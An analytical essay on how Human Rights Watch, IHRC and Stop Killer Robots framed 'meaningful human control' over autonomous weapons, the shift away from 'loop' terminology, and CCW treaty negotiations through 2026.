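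The argument from dignity had changed since 2016, when Human Rights Watch and IHRC wrote that meaningful human control "protects the dignity of civilians and soldiers alike". If control protects dignity, it is not obvious why states should ban a weapon that humans control. The reason may be that the human controls where and when the weapon attacks, but not whom it kills. A commander who limits a weapon to one field for ten seconds has made a judgement about the field, but sensor readings still determine which person in it the weapon kills. On this view, control over area and time might be enough for attacks on empty vehicles but not for attacks on people.

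But most military vehicles have people in them. A shell that homes in on the heat of a tank's engine will usually kill the crew, and the 2019 paper does not make clear whether such a shell counts as targeting people. The South Korean sentry robot SGR-1 does target people directly, so the ban would cover its reported automatic mode however well soldiers supervised it.

The coalition took some time to commit to this ban. In November 2019 it wrote that the treaty "could" prohibit these systems. Three months later, Docherty wrote that the proposed treaty "prohibits" them, but in May 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Commentary for the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2020) used "could" again.

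Stop Killer Robots' 2021 guide for policy makers, *Stopping Killer Robots*, shows no such hesitation. It keeps the general duty and the positive obligations, and puts systems that target people first among those to ban. It recommends that governments oppose systems "designed to target humans", which would presumably leave the tank-hunting shell legal. It is also more specific about weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. These include systems for which nobody can limit where or for how long they operate, and systems whose users cannot predict or understand what will trigger an attack.

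The guide applies "killer robots" to all autonomous weapons, which it defines as systems that detect a target with sensors and can apply force for a time without further human approval. It does not use the term "fully autonomous weapon". In 2019 the coalition used "killer robots" only for weapons without meaningful human control. Under the new definition, a Phalanx in automatic mode is a killer robot, though the treaty might well allow it.

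### "Control" or "judgment"?

The United States and Israel preferred the phrase "appropriate human judgment". In 2016 Human Rights Watch and IHRC wrote that this phrase "seems to aim at the same idea", but they thought "control" might have a different connotation, since it was more likely to ensure that a person could reverse a machine's decision.

By February 2020 Docherty considered "judgment" insufficient. She argued that it refers to thinking, whereas someone with control can also act to make the machine follow their reasoning. She rejected "intervention" too, because a person can interfere in events without directing them. Her legal example was the *Nicaragua* case, where US funding of the contras counted as unlawful intervention but not as effective control. In its May commentary, the coalition said only that the alternatives "could be insufficient".

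Docherty's argument would explain why Human Rights Watch replaced "intervention" with "control" in its own definition, but she made it almost five years after the change, so it may not have been the reason.

Her case rests partly on dictionary definitions, which would matter little if states defined the term in the treaty. Israel's position better shows why the choice of word mattered. Human Rights Watch and IHRC reported that Israel considered appropriate human judgement already built into the design, testing and deployment of weapons. On that view, an army could satisfy the requirement before a weapon had encountered any target. The coalition wanted people to know the circumstances of each attack, though it could have required that under the term "judgement" too. "Control" makes that weaker reading harder to defend but doesn't rule it out, because some of the coalition's own components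 of control are design features.

The coalition also had reasons for choosing "meaningful" over other adjectives. Docherty quoted Article 36's view that "appropriate" depends on the context, while "effective" and "sufficient" depend on the outcome. An army that hit only lawful targets might call its control effective even if no one had thought about any of the attacks.

### Is the standard too vague?

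*Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article on the ethics and reliability of such systems, calls the language of meaningful human control "problematic at best" because interpretations vary so widely. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Roff and Moyes, who worked for Article 36, explained that some details had deliberately been left open to encourage discussion and agreement, but wrote that it was now time to settle what the phrase meant. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), which supports regulation, lists the need for new diplomatic language as one reason a treaty is difficult.

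Docherty replied that the law often relies on similar standards. Command responsibility, for example, depends on "effective command and control", and a state's responsibility for an armed group can depend on "effective control". The word "meaningful" also has precedents, including in Canadian government principles on consulting Indigenous peoples. She expected court decisions, legal commentaries and government positions to make the term clearer over time.

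The precedents show that a treaty can use an undefined term, but clarification can take a long time. As Human Rights Watch and IHRC noted in 2016, the International Court of Justice did not explain in *Nicaragua* what would have counted as effective control. It said more 21 years later in the Bosnia case.

Courts use "effective control" to assign responsibility after something has gone wrong. But the coalition's treaty would forbid states to *develop* certain weapons, so engineers and military lawyers would need to know beforehand whether a design was legal. The coalition argued that clear prohibitions are easier to monitor and enforce.

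Docherty also replied that the components already give the standard some content. They do give an army factors to consider. But the coalition wrote that none of them is sufficient alone, and it did not specify which ones a treaty should make compulsory. In June, Docherty went a little further in *The Need for and Elements of a New Treaty* (2020), writing that a treaty should include such components as "prerequisites" for control, though her list might be incomplete.

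The coalition also set no thresholds, such as a minimum number of seconds for deliberation or a maximum search area. A drone might, for example, hunt for radar stations over a whole province for two days. Its owner could point out that it is reliable, attacks only equipment and has an override. A critic could answer that the area is too large and the flight too long for anyone to know what is near each radar station. Both arguments would use the coalition's components, and the proposal gives no way to decide between them. Human Rights Watch and IHRC had themselves objected to the Pentagon's word "appropriate" on similar grounds in 2013.

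Exact figures are too much to expect from an outline for negotiators, and any figure would suit some weapons better than others, but states could at least decide which components are indispensable. Bode and Watts, who supported a treaty based on meaningful human control, proposed three. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice instead of simply trusting it. These requirements would rule out many of the trade-offs that the coalition's list permits, but an operator with six seconds has little time to scrutinise a choice. A treaty that adopted them would therefore have to restrict the missile defences that Docherty expected it to leave alone, or make an exception for them.

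## What became of the two vocabularies after 2016?

Human Rights Watch and IHRC used the loop terms less and less after 2016, and their treaty reports of 2020 and July 2021 do not use them. Between 2016 and 2020, the terms mostly described weapons, while "meaningful human control" was what the campaigners wanted the law to require.

Six publications show the change. The earliest is the April 2016 memorandum on meaningful human control by Human Rights Watch and IHRC. Later that year, their *Making the Case* answered 16 objections to a ban. Human Rights Watch's *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* introduced the weapons and the campaign to general readers. The article is dated January 2017 but was written before a CCW conference in December 2016.

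In *Heed the Call* (2018), Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic assessed autonomous weapons under the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war that protects people through "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" when no treaty covers a case. Their "New Weapons, Proven Precedent" collected legal models for the treaty that Stop Killer Robots wanted, and their *Areas of Alignment* (2021) compared states' proposals for such a treaty.

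| Publication | "Loop" in the authors' own voice | "Loop" in quotations |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016 memorandum | 1 | 0 |
| "Making the Case" (2016) | 1 | 1, in a note |
| "The Growing International Movement" (2017) | 5 | 1 |
| "Heed the Call" (2018), main text | 0 | 2 |
| "New Weapons, Proven Precedent" (2020) | 0 | 0 |
| "Areas of Alignment" (2021) | 0 | 0 |

The counts leave out eight notes in "Making the Case" that cite "Out of the Loop", a law article by Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher. Thurnher is the army lawyer whose remark about a rubber stamp appeared in the 2012 report.

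### The loop as description

In "Making the Case", Human Rights Watch and IHRC used "human in the loop" to describe weapons they did not want to ban. They argued that semi-autonomous weapons can be as precise as fully autonomous ones but "keep a human in the loop on decisions to fire". An army could therefore get much of the military benefit while still having a human decide whether to fire.

The 2017 article uses the most loop terms and stays closest to the 2012 report. In it, Human Rights Watch describes the weapons as selecting targets and using force "without any human input or interaction", which is the 2012 definition of a human out of the loop. It adds that people often call them "human-out-of-the-loop" weapons, and repeats the old warning that humans could start to fade out of the loop. But in describing what the campaign wants, it says that weapons, attacks and police violence should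 always remain under meaningful human control.

By then Human Rights Watch was also using the categories loosely. The article says the South Korean sentry robot SGR-1 has an "on-the-loop" setting, although soldiers decide whether it fires, which puts a human *in* the loop. It also associates Iron Dome with a human on the loop, although the 2012 report said that an operator had to give the command to fire. Neither slip affected the campaign's demands, which now depended on whether control was meaningful. According to the article, one of the SGR-1's developers said that the original version could fire automatically, and that customers had asked for safeguards because they feared the gun might make a mistake.

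The main text of "Heed the Call" uses the loop terms only when quoting Clearpath Robotics and Greece. Clearpath, a Canadian company, pledged in 2014 not to make "weaponized robots that remove humans from the loop". Greece told the CCW in April 2018 that commanders and operators should remain "on the loop" to ensure appropriate human judgement and protect human dignity. Human Rights Watch and IHRC cited Greece's statement as a moral objection to fully autonomous weapons. But a human on the loop only supervises, so Greece's wording could permit much of what they opposed.

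The terms disappeared partly because of the kind of report Human Rights Watch and IHRC were writing. Comparing treaty proposals requires less classification of existing weapons than introducing the subject to general readers. But "Heed the Call" has a background chapter where the categories would have fitted. There, Human Rights Watch and IHRC drew the old distinction between in and out of the loop without using the labels, explaining that fully autonomous weapons go beyond armed drones because no human would make the final decision to use force in an individual attack.

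"Control" also had a richer legal history. Human Rights Watch and IHRC had already cited treaties and court cases, and in 2020 they added a survey by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center of 36 sets of principles for artificial intelligence, 64 per cent of which included human control of technology. These documents mostly concern civilian technology, so they show that the idea was familiar but don't establish what a soldier must do.

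### When does someone have to be in control?

The loop terms had one advantage over "control". A human in the loop has to act before the weapon fires, but someone could claim to have controlled a weapon by designing it carefully months earlier. Some critics of a ban argued that control during design and deployment was enough, provided the weapon then behaved predictably.

Human Rights Watch and IHRC replied in "Making the Case" that such weapons would not be predictable. Parts of a large program can interact in ways that nobody has tested, and a system that learns may change after its programmers have finished it. This is a good argument against complicated weapons that learn, but it is weaker against simple ones, since a sensor-fused shell that looks for hot engines may do exactly what its designers expect.

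Their other argument was about timing. Whether expected civilian harm is excessive depends on the circumstances when a weapon strikes, and a commander who launches it has to predict those circumstances. In a passage that Human Rights Watch and IHRC quoted, Schmitt and Thurnher thought that people could still make the necessary judgements, though sometimes earlier than usual.

The argument about timing applies even to a perfectly predictable weapon. If a school bus enters the search area after the commander has checked the area, the shell may still strike the bus. But an ordinary artillery shell also takes time to land, and nobody concludes that its crew has no control. The two cases differ in degree, depending on how much can change between the human judgement and the strike. This is a good reason for the limits on time and area in the coalition's 2019 proposal.

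Human Rights Watch and IHRC had been much more sceptical of such limits before 2019. In 2016 some critics suggested allowing fully autonomous weapons only where they posed little risk to civilians, such as in deserts or under the sea. In reply, Human Rights Watch and IHRC cited cluster munitions, whose defenders had said that an army could lawfully fire them at an isolated target in the desert. Armies then used them in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. "Heed the Call" again rejected limits on location as a substitute for a ban, and argued that they would not stop the weapons from spreading to less scrupulous users or protect the dignity of enemy soldiers.

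These positions are formally consistent with the later proposal. The earlier limits would have applied to weapons without meaningful human control, while the later ones help create that control. In practice the distinction is hard to maintain, because tight limits are much of what gives a commander control over a sensor-fused shell. The same shell, behaving the same way, could be called either a fully autonomous weapon under regulation or a sensor-based weapon under meaningful human control.

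The warning about cluster munitions applies to both descriptions, since an army that owns the shell might use it over a town. The 2019 proposal would make that illegal. But in 2016 Human Rights Watch and IHRC argued that regulations are harder to enforce than a ban, because monitors must judge every use rather than just check whether the weapon exists. The coalition's positive obligations share this weakness. The proposed ban on weapons that target people partly avoids it, because the ban does not depend on how well an army supervises those weapons.

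### Is a call for control a call for a ban?

In "Heed the Call", Human Rights Watch and IHRC wrote that a requirement for human control is "effectively equivalent to a ban on weapons without it", and they made the same argument in "Areas of Alignment". The argument allowed them to count support for human control as support for prohibiting weapons that lack it.

The campaign's position looked much stronger by April 2018. The number of states calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons had risen from nine in November 2015 to 14 a year later and 26 by then. At that month's CCW meeting, almost every state that spoke stressed the need to keep human control over the use of force.

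The equivalence holds only if everyone means the same thing by control, and the statements Human Rights Watch and IHRC quoted differ considerably. Pakistan described a general sense that humans should have "direct control and supervision" at all times. The European Union wanted people to make decisions about lethal force and to have "sufficient control" over the weapons they use. The UN secretary-general wrote that all sides seemed to agree on "human oversight" at a minimum. Someone who watches a screen and can press a stop button provides oversight, but may not have the direct control Pakistan described. Human Rights Watch and IHRC acknowledged that the term was still undefined. A state could therefore support "human control" and later, without contradicting itself, oppose a ban on a weapon the campaigners considered uncontrolled.

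### How governments described the human role

In December 2016 the CCW's members replaced their informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts, a more formal body that could recommend a new agreement. In 2018 and 2019 they adopted 11 guiding principles. Under one of these, "human-machine interaction" should ensure that any use of the weapons complies with international law. That principle describes the result states wanted, but not how much a person has to do to achieve it. Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic reported that Sri Lanka and Algeria said the principles were not enough.

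Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic counted the terms used at the group's September 2020 meeting, in which 56 of the CCW's 125 member states took part. Of the 46 states that spoke, at least 30 used the term "human control". At least 16 referred to "meaningful human control", though this number includes states that only mentioned it as a term others favoured. So "control" had become the usual word among the states that spoke, but probably only a minority of them had adopted the campaigners' full phrase. In the meeting summary, the chair did not choose one term and reported a widely held view that the laws of war require "human control, involvement or judgement".

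Governments also disagreed about what humans should control. Sweden and Mexico referred to control over the use of force, as the coalition did in its general duty. Most governments that addressed the point referred to control over weapons systems, often throughout a system's life, from design to use. UNIDIR had raised the same question in 2014.

The idea of a human on the loop returned in these discussions as part of control. Argentina wanted a person to be able to intervene or abort an operation at any point. Ireland, citing a paper it had written with eight other states, wanted people to be able to supervise a weapon and interrupt or deactivate its autonomous functions. These powers resemble the override that defined a human on the loop in 2012. Argentina's version is stricter than the coalition's proposal in one respect. Nobody can call back a sensor-fused shell after firing it, so it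 would fail Argentina's test even over an empty field, where it might pass the coalition's.

States agreed more on some of the other components. At least 12 said that people must understand how a weapon works. At least 13, including France, Pakistan and Turkey, objected to using autonomous weapons against people. Cuba proposed a sliding scale, with stricter rules for machines that are more autonomous and more lethal.

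Russia had not attended, and later said the meeting had "no official status". Its objection helped delay the CCW's annual meeting that November, and the members did not agree on a programme for 2021 until April of that year.

### From Geneva in 2021 to Geneva in 2026

The CCW's members hold a Review Conference every five years, and the campaigners treated the one in December 2021 as a deadline. Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021), written with IHRC, warns of "losing meaningful human control over the use of force" and asks states to support a binding treaty. It also suggests other forums for negotiating one if the CCW fails, such as the UN General Assembly or an independent process like those that banned landmines and cluster munitions.

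On 17 December 2021 the conference ended without an agreement to start negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2021) still defined killer robots by their lack of meaningful human control, and Steve Goose said that countries needed "a different avenue" to prohibit them.

The United States kept its own vocabulary. In January 2023 the Department of Defense reissued its directive on autonomy in weapons. According to the International Human Rights Clinic, it closely follows the 2012 version. The new directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch had dropped the word "intervention" from its own definition by 2015.

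Human Rights Watch (2023) and IHRC also objected to the directive's narrow reach. It applies only to the Department of Defense, so it doesn't cover the police, border guards or the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been actively involved in using armed drones. They asked the department to make its reviews of autonomous weapons transparent and limit its use of waivers, and they asked the United States to adopt national laws on the subject.

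In September 2026 the CCW's expert group agreed on a "set of elements" for a possible agreement. The next Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November to the morning of 21 November. By Stop Killer Robots' count, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument. In 2018 Human Rights Watch and IHRC had counted more than 100, including all the members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. The two counts may use different methods, so the lower figure is not good evidence that support had fallen.

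The CCW decides by consensus, so even a large majority could not open negotiations, and the conference did not agree to begin them. It gave the expert group a mandate until 2028 but did not settle what legal force the group's text would have. Governments could therefore agree on wording about human control and still disagree about whether it binds them.
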